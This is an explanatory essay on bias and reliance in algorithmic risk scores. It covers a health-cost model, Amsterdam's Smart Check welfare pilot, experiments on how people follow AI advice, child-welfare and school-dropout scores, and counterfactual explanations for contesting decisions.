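Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

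The researchers then contacted the software's maker, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The maker and the researchers next tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, they were still working on a better target for a future version.

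The fault was easy to fix, but someone had to know to look for it. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten of the most widely used products, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. A developer who switched to predicting health would probably have dropped in that ranking. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the software as "competently predicting the wrong thing", and warn that an audit that doesn't question the target may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to record who chose the target and which alternatives they considered.

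Some of this checking can start early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared possible targets using records from only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and identified cost as the biased one. Somebody still has to propose the targets to compare. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of predictors affects which patients a cost model selects. When the target is biased, adding predictors can do harm. For example, a patient's distance from the nearest clinic may improve a prediction of cost because people who live far away get less care.

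### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019, when Dutch attempts to detect fraud by computer were becoming a national scandal. Over six years, the tax authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or their children, of childcare-benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how the city tried to do better.

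When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit her home. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was to take over the first screening. The city wanted it to flag fewer people for investigation, with a higher share of real problems among them, and to avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

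The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a kind of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a particular score. Smart Check used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It didn't use gender, nationality or age, and the developers also avoided likely stand-ins such as postcodes. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) attributes many biases to models that use such sensitive information, but leaving it out did not prevent bias in Smart Check.

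The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with foreigners' applications, the model would have learned to do the same. It had the same problem as the health-cost score, because it predicted what staff had decided about an application, which may differ from whether anything was wrong with it. A readable model doesn't solve this, because it lets people see how much a second address adds to a score but not whether those who labelled the cases treated second addresses fairly.

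### Two verdicts on the same model

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, so it chose to measure fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's total size. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the first version of the model.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
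|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

On the first three measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. On the fourth it treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The explanation lies in the base rates, which we can work out from the table. The false positive share and the false positive rate count the same wrong flags, but the second divides by only those people who did not warrant investigation. If p is the base rate, then

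1 − p = false positive share / false positive rate.

This gives 0.1768 / 0.4388 = 0.40 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.1370 / 0.2586 = 0.53 for Dutch applicants, so the base rates of applicants who warranted investigation were about 60% and 47%. Correct flags were therefore easier to make among non-Dutch applicants. The true positive rates were about 59% and 44%, so the model also missed a larger share of the Dutch applicants who warranted investigation.

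Base rates this high resemble those of the past investigations in the training data, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The table is therefore good evidence that the measures disagree, but it is unreliable for estimating how many ordinary applicants the model would have flagged.

The city argued that the false discovery rate is mainly about efficiency, while the false positive share shows the effect on vulnerable groups. That is defensible, but the false positive share divides by everyone in a group, so two groups can have the same share even though blameless people in the group with the higher base rate are wrongly flagged more often. With base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, equal shares would mean that the model wrongly flagged blameless non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as often as blameless Dutch ones. This hardly matters among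 ordinary applicants, where base rates of 8% and 6%, for example, would give a ratio of only 1.02. The false positive share is also practical to measure because it needs outcomes only for the people the model flags.

### Reweighting the training data

In a "pre-pilot", the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with non-Western nationalities nearly twice as often as those with Western ones. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

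The city then tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way, which organisations rarely do. They were biased too, but in the opposite direction, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, which means that they made some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 were investigation-worthy, and 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 were. (These numbers are invented.) Overall, half were worthy. The developers give each group's cases weights that bring its own rate to a half:

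| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model gains less from features that stand in for nationality. Reweighting removes some of the caseworkers' error if they had labelled non-Western applicants unfairly, but makes the scores less accurate if the groups really differed. The training data alone can't show which is true.

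In tests before the pilot, reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct the bias against men, which remained. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap grew after reweighting. The city had not included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis. But internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live pilot.

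### The pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot ran from June to August 2023. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The model screened nearly 1,600 new applications. An employee checked each flag before a full investigation began, and a different employee made the final decision on the benefit.

The model failed at what the city had built it to do. It increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot.

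The two accounts of the pilot differ on whether caseworkers still screened applications. Pulitzer Center reports that a human also reviewed each application, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the model with them. Both may be describing the checks on flagged applications. If so, nobody independently screened the same applications as the model, and any comparison with caseworkers relied on their earlier record.

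### Why the bias may have reversed

Excessive reweighting can't fully explain why the nationality gap reversed. The bias against men, which was still there before the pilot, also reversed, even though the city had not reweighted by sex. Something else must have contributed, such as a change in the applicants or the people judging them, or chance. Reweighting may still have affected the direction of the nationality gap. Without it, the same shift might only have narrowed the original model's large gap.

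The training data were unrepresentative. The model learned to separate justified investigations from needless ones among people who had already aroused suspicion, but it then had to screen every applicant. Patterns that hold in the first group may fail in the second. However, the pre-pilot test also used ordinary applications, so the unrepresentative data explain why the model was fragile better than why the two tests gave opposite results.

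Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, and the arithmetic supports this. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. If half the training cases were worth investigating, 7% of real applicants are, and nothing else differs, the odds for a real applicant with that score are 1.27 × 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with a real probability above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

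A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports treats the bias as a separate and more puzzling problem, but the bias and the number of investigations may be connected, because the gap between groups can change direction as the threshold moves. Suppose that, among 100 blameless applicants in each group, 30 Dutch and 25 non-Dutch applicants score above 0.56, while 5 Dutch and 8 non-Dutch applicants score above 0.8. The lower threshold would then wrongly flag more Dutch applicants, while the higher one would wrongly flag more non-Dutch applicants.

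Chance could also explain part of the reversal. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher would mean about 98 women were wrongly flagged. That difference of 18 is about 1.4 standard deviations, and chance would often produce one that large. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the difference would be about 2.1 standard deviations, which is harder to attribute to chance. But when many groups are compared, chance will occasionally produce a gap of that size too.

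Finally, the people judging the applications may have changed. Whether a flag counts as wrong depends on an investigator's subjective opinion. If the pilot staff were more willing than the pre-pilot experts to find fault with applications from men and foreigners, the model would appear to wrongly flag more women and Dutch nationals, even if it flagged the same people.

Three months of data is too little to show which of these explanations is right, but two further tests would help. The first would compare the original and reweighted models on the same pilot applications, which is possible because the city produced results for both. In the second, two investigators would judge the same files without seeing each other's conclusions. If they often disagreed, we could have little confidence in any measure calculated from their labels.

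### Narrowing one gap need not widen another

After reweighting, the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants narrowed, but the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports says this was mathematically guaranteed, because when base rates differ, reducing bias in false positive rates "will invariably" increase bias in false discovery rates, in the share of applicants flagged, or in both.

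The impossibility theorem rules out closing all the gaps completely, but it doesn't rule out narrowing some without widening the others. If the city had randomly discarded half of its first model's flags in each group, the false positive rates would have fallen to 22% and 13% and the shares flagged to 27% and 17%, halving both gaps. The false discovery rates would have stayed at 33% and 40%.

Discarding flags at random would also miss more real problems. Better evidence, like the lender's records of savings, can narrow the gaps without missing more of them. If the base rates stay at 60% and 47% and new information lets the model catch 75% of the cases worth investigating in both groups, its false positive rates become 21% for non-Dutch applicants and 15% for Dutch ones.

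| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Better-informed model |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 18 | 6 |
| Share flagged | 18 | 10 |
| False discovery rate | 6 | 2 |

All three gaps are smaller, and they remain smaller if we compare the rates by dividing one by the other.

Reweighting added no information about any applicant, so a trade-off was much more likely. For example, if it had given both groups a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 35%, the false discovery rates would have been 32% for non-Dutch applicants and 44% for Dutch ones. A city still has reason to look for better data, because not every improvement has to cause a new unfairness.

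### The city, the recipients and the limits of the audit

Many of Smart Check's builders did not think the pilot showed the idea was hopeless. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Groot Wassink said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed such bias. The project had cost the city roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

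The city remained open to algorithms in general. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the city's audit office dated October, shortly before the pilot officially ended, the city's executive argued that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, and that a well-designed algorithm can reduce bias. The executive also agreed to discuss with the elected council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is free of bias. That discussion would have been more useful before the pilot, which council members heard about only in the month the city had planned to start it.

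The people Smart Check would have screened had objected much earlier through the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's criticism persuaded the city to use fewer features and drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was "disproportionate". On its website Open Research Amsterdam, the city now says only that the council "provided valuable input".

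The council's figure of 3% also supports a statistical objection, since most flags tend to be wrong when the outcome is rare. At that rate, a model with the error rates from the lender's trial would flag 21 fraudulent and 97 honest applicants in every 1,000. Smart Check screened for mistakes as well as fraud, and mistakes are more common, so its flags would have been right more often than in this example. But the council could learn little about what its members would face from the system's accuracy on past investigations, where about half the cases had something wrong with them.

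Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected that correcting the bias against migrants as a group could leave a bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The published audit can't rule this out. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals. The totals split the applicants in eight separate ways, such as into men and women or into Dutch and non-Dutch. Separate totals for women and for non-Dutch applicants don't show the results for non-Dutch women.

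The arrangement also required trusting the city, which could have sent false figures, although the journalists saw no sign that it did and the results largely matched its internal reports. More worryingly, the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they led to the same conclusions. An outsider with the original records and a saved copy of each version could have found out why.

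Amsterdam has gone back to screening by caseworkers. The city's own analysis found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, and that de Zwart's worry about hidden combinations of biases applies to them too. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

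## Studies of the people who use predictions

In most systems, a caseworker, doctor or loan officer sees the prediction and decides what to do. Predictions then help only if that person follows the correct ones and rejects the wrong ones. Researchers test whether people do this by giving them predictions, some of them wrong, and recording what they decide.

### Appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. There are four cases:

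| | User follows the prediction | User rejects the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Prediction is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A doctor who agrees with a correct prediction hasn't necessarily relied on it, because they might have made the same diagnosis without it. Some experiments therefore ask users for their own answer before showing them the prediction. The table also suits diagnoses better than forecasts, because a score of 0.2 isn't necessarily wrong if the borrower defaults. For this reason, most experiments use tasks with a known answer.

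Suppose a model is right in a share a of cases. The user follows a share c of its right answers, and replaces a share r of its wrong answers with right ones. Then

joint accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × r.

A user improves on the model only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. This means (1 − a) × r must be greater than a × (1 − c), where a is the model's accuracy, r is the share of its wrong answers she corrects, and c is the share of its right answers she keeps. This gets harder as models improve. If a model is right 90% of the time and she rejects 5% of its right answers, she has to correct 45% of its wrong ones to match its accuracy.

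### From algorithm aversion to over-reliance

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" after finding that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even one who had done worse. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible despite seeming to conflict, since seeing a mistake can put people off a tool they would otherwise have favoured. Both of these early findings concern how much people rely on algorithms, and provide little evidence about whether they do so in the right cases.

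Later experiments include deliberately wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the right ones may have helped. A real product might also be wrong less often. Still, experience did not fully protect readers from wrong suggestions.

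Wrong advice can also change what people do without changing what they believe. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists received wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate, an effect that would not have shown up in their diagnoses alone.

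Experience with a tool may not reveal its errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of their views on AI or the system's reliability. Because the label affected how physicians dosed patients, it also influenced the evidence they could have used to discover the error.

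### Are people and models better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. This loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as most users of scores do.

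The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
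| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

One suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The example fits this, since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks. If the explanation is right, a human reviewer is a weak safeguard when an organisation bought a model because it outperformed its staff.

The experiments predate current models, and researchers may have chosen tasks unlike those in real workplaces. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision, so the average is weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

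### Accuracy figures and uncertainty displays

Telling people how accurate a model is does not ensure that they rely on it appropriately. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) told 27 people that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time, then gave them visual puzzles. The participants solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. They would probably have done much better by following the AI every time. Because every participant saw the accuracy figure, the experiment can't show whether it helped at all.

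Users can also trust predictions too much. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. Knowing how often a model is wrong overall doesn't help a clinician tell whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

An uncertainty display shows how uncertain a particular prediction is, for example by giving a probability for each possible answer. The evidence for these displays is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, while a 2024 experiment by Marusich and colleagues found that uncertainty information improved decisions. In a second puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 20 people in each group, those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's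 errors, while those who saw explanations written by a language model corrected 16.2%. The difference could be due to chance. The two groups also received answers from different AI systems, so one system's errors may have been easier to spot.

People may also fail to make full use of the probabilities they see. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from the 60.5% people achieved to 69.5% if a simple rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and kept the person's answer otherwise. The calculation was made after the experiment, using responses from people who saw the same display, so the rule needs testing on new people.

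### Explanations

Explanations often make people follow a model more without helping them notice its mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and some also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy, but they made participants follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

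*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that the odds of a correct decision were 16% higher when advice came with an explanation, a small benefit. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. An explanation that only makes people more likely to follow advice will raise accuracy as long as the model is usually right, but it will do harm in cases or groups of people where the model is usually wrong.

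Results in medicine also vary. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. But *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study in which similar maps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions.

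The best result for explanations comes from Cohen and colleagues' third experiment, which used logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI answered six in ten questions correctly.

| What people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
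| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the last group did better than the AI alone, probably because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation and find the wrong one. A forecast can't be checked this way. A loan officer can read that an applicant's short employment history raised her risk score, but the information he has doesn't show whether she will default.

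Users could instead learn from outcomes when to believe a model's explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people received both explanations and this feedback, they and the model together tended to outperform the better of the two alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. The uncertainty range for the first estimate includes zero, and no experiment assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

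Even if feedback works, few people who use scores get much of it. A loan officer waits months to learn whether a borrower has defaulted, and never learns whether the applicants he refused would have repaid.

### What caseworkers said about the scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines real decisions in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Laboratory tasks, by contrast, usually involve one person, invented stakes and a fixed set of facts. The researchers transcribed 41 recorded meetings covering 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. These teams were supposed to form a first view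 before looking at the score.

The teams welcomed scores that agreed with their own judgment and never questioned them. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but found the middle of the scale useless. "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means," one caseworker said of a 12. Another team was indifferent to an 8, although children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal. The screen showed the predicted removal rate for every score, but the caseworkers discussed only the number from 1 to 20. They seem to have read the midpoint of a ranking as even odds, although even a score of 20 meant only a 35% chance of removal.

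When a score contradicted their view, the caseworkers usually discounted it, saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular risk factors such as alcohol, and that it didn't account for context. Some of these objections were sound, since the tool didn't use the current allegation, but several caseworkers wrongly assumed that it used parents' criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, with scores of 16 and 20.

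The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions, which they took as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. This is weaker evidence than the transcripts. The estimate is imprecise, since a score ten points higher could have multiplied the odds of an investigation by anything from about 0.4 to 1.8. Scores and decisions would also have been associated if the caseworkers had ignored the scores but judged risk as the tool did, so the test doesn't isolate the scores' influence.

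The transcripts contain information that laboratory tasks and records of decisions lack. A record shows that a team declined to investigate a child with a score of 19, but not whether the team overlooked the score, misunderstood it or had a good reason to reject it. One team justified such a decision by saying the agency had already investigated the family's past problems. A laboratory task would have left out much of what the caseworkers knew, such as which informants to believe and which services a family was already receiving.

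The study did not follow what happened to the children, so its transcripts don't show who was right. The caseworkers were new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them.

Another field study, described in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, spent two years at a child welfare agency where an algorithm's assessment of a child's needs affected how much foster parents were paid. Good foster homes were scarce, so caseworkers often manipulated the scores to raise the pay. A laboratory experiment would probably never produce this behaviour, because participants have neither the means nor a motive to change a score that the researchers supply.

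### Trials in child protection

A score may still help users who rarely follow it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in another child protection agency, using a similar score from the same developers. Teams could consult the score for a random set of families, and did so in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the agency investigated the same share of families in both groups.

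The teams did not achieve this by investigating more high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes and think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had recently changed. The teams may also have considered which children an investigation would help, while the score estimated only each child's risk.

In a second trial, users responded more directly to the scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) examined 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. The supervisors placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for the others. They later received fewer new reports of maltreatment.

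Together, the two trials suggest that how often users follow a score is a poor measure of its value.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Accurate predictions can also have little benefit. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to predict whether the student would finish high school on time. It labelled students low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined its predictions for about 215,000 students. The system ranked students by risk well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of the high-risk students.

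To test whether the warnings helped students graduate, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, who were nearly identical apart from their labels. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all. The estimate applies only to students near the line, and the effect may differ for those at much higher risk.

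The schools may have lacked the means to act. The department advised them to attend to high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department did not prescribe how to act on the scores or systematically record what schools did. It is therefore unclear whether schools didn't treat students differently because of the labels, or did give them help that didn't work.

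Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts, and within a school, students' own test scores and backgrounds added little to predictions of who would graduate. They argue that choosing students by the characteristics of their schools and districts would have raised graduation rates just as much. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring mainly helps students with failing grades, for example, individual data would still be useful. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places that are less segregated or otherwise very different, such as New York City.

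The scores also differed between groups. Among students whose real chance of graduating on time was 80%, the predicted chance was about 35% for White students and about 60% for non-White students. Both figures were low enough for a high-risk label, so these students would all have received the same label. But a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first. The system's unfairness therefore depended partly on how each school used it, which nobody recorded.

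### Testing the model and its users together

A human reviewer can make a fair model's results unfair. Suppose the lender's model performs exactly as in its trial in two groups of 1,000 applicants. In each group, it flags 160 people, 90 of whom would have repaid. Its false positive rate is 10% in both, so an audit of the model would find no difference between them. A loan officer then approves 20% of the flagged applicants in group A and 5% in group B (both rates are invented), choosing them no better than chance. The lender now refuses about 72 good borrowers in group A and 86 in group B, so the false positive rates of the final decisions are 8% and 9.5%.

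Eiermann and colleagues cite studies in which a risk tool's effects varied with characteristics that officials could see but the tool did not use, such as race or poverty. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that at a child abuse hotline, less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than senior workers' did. It found no evidence that this difference varied with the child's race, but similar families could still get different decisions depending on who was on duty.

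Reviewers can also make results fairer. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children at unusually high rates, and teams with the score investigated fewer of them. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the score protected Hispanic and low-income children from some investigations that the score alone would have prompted. This estimate is less certain because the score alone didn't decide any family's case in the trial. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in Northampton County.

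Because the effect can be good or bad, an organisation has to test the model with the people who will use it. It should record the score, the reviewer's first judgement, the final decision and the outcome, and compare error rates by group before and after review. It could measure the score's effect by showing it in a random half of cases.

Ferrario and colleagues also assess the person and the model together. They treat complementarity, where the pair makes smaller errors than either would alone, as one sign of reliability but not a necessary one. For example, a doctor who always deferred to a perfect model would be perfectly reliable, even though the pair could not do better than the model alone. Researchers can measure complementarity only once they know the right answers, so a caseworker can't use it to decide whether to trust the next score. It also doesn't account for the time and other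 resources a decision takes. If a pair makes slightly fewer errors only because the reviewer spends an extra hour on each case, that hour might do more good elsewhere.

Ferrario and colleagues define complementarity by prediction errors, though they allow that other objectives could be used instead. The teams in Grimon and Mills's child protection trial seem to have helped children without trying to predict what the score predicted, so comparing prediction errors could have missed this. Comparing outcomes would show the benefit, but it requires many more cases, especially for small groups. Only 4% of the children in the trial were Black, and Grimon and Mills urge caution about the results for this group.

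## Court cases and complaints: what the person affected can check and contest

The person a score describes often learns only the decision, while the doctor or caseworker who uses the score can see it. Yet the person described may be the only one who knows of a mistake in her record, such as a debt she has already repaid. Whether she can get it corrected depends on what the organisation tells her and whether anyone has to consider her objection.

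### Three uses of an explanation

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes that an explanation can serve:

- *Justification* concerns whether it is right to use the model at all. Experts produce the evidence, for example through validation studies and audits, and the public is entitled to know that it exists.
- *Recourse* tells a person what to change to get a better decision next time.
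- *Contestability* gives a person information she can use as a basis for demanding that the organisation revoke a decision it has already made.

A refused loan applicant may want a justification, advice on recourse, and a way to contest the refusal, but each requires different information. The lender's error rates help to justify its model but do not show whether the lender recorded her income correctly. Advice on recourse is based on the assumption that the refusal was right. Someone who contests a refusal suspects that it was wrong, and the lender may prefer that she doesn't find out. Huang and Grote therefore require only that the information for contesting a decision show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review.

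They then ask how well counterfactual explanations serve this purpose. Such an explanation describes a change to a person's record that would have changed the decision. Suppose the lender's logistic regression uses the total

z = −2.6 + 3 × (debts / income) − 0.2 × (years in current job),

and the lender refuses anyone with a score above 0.2. An applicant earns 30,000, owes 15,000 and has been in her job for one year. Her total is −1.3 and her score is 0.214, so the lender refuses her. (These numbers are invented.) Any one of these changes would have got her the loan:

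| Change to her record | New score |
|---|---|
| Debts of 14,000 | 0.198 |
| Income of 32,000 | 0.199 |
| Two years in her job | 0.182 |

Software finds changes that would reverse a decision by testing altered versions of the person's record, usually searching for the smallest such change. The method doesn't require access to the model's inner workings, so it also works for neural networks.

These statements can mislead even as advice for next time, because each changes one fact and holds the others fixed. If the applicant moves to a new job that pays 33,000, her years in the job drop to zero, her score rises to 0.225, and the lender refuses her again.

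### Which errors a counterfactual exposes

Huang and Grote give the example of a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. Suppose the applicant above really owes 9,000. She will realise that the lender's records are wrong if it tells her that debts of 14,000 would have been low enough, but not if it tells her that another year in her job would have been enough. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should show her the record and ask whether it is correct, which is cheaper and catches the mistake every time.

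Counterfactuals are more useful for exposing discrimination. A job candidate has a strong basis for a complaint if the employer would have interviewed him had he been white, with everything else the same. But the employer may truthfully tell him only that another internship would have been enough. The explanations that help people contest a decision are mostly about things they can't change, so software that looks for useful advice will tend to omit those explanations. Checking one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might still reject a Black woman if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With two protected characteristics there are three combinations to check, and with five there are 31.

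A counterfactual about race also fails to detect discrimination through stand-ins for race. If the model uses postcodes but not race, changing the applicant's race doesn't change the prediction. She would have to ask about her postcode, and know that postcodes can stand in for race.

A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about one person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron in the body. He can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him, but only if he knows a good deal about nutrition and his illness. Even then, the prediction may be right for a different reason, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness.

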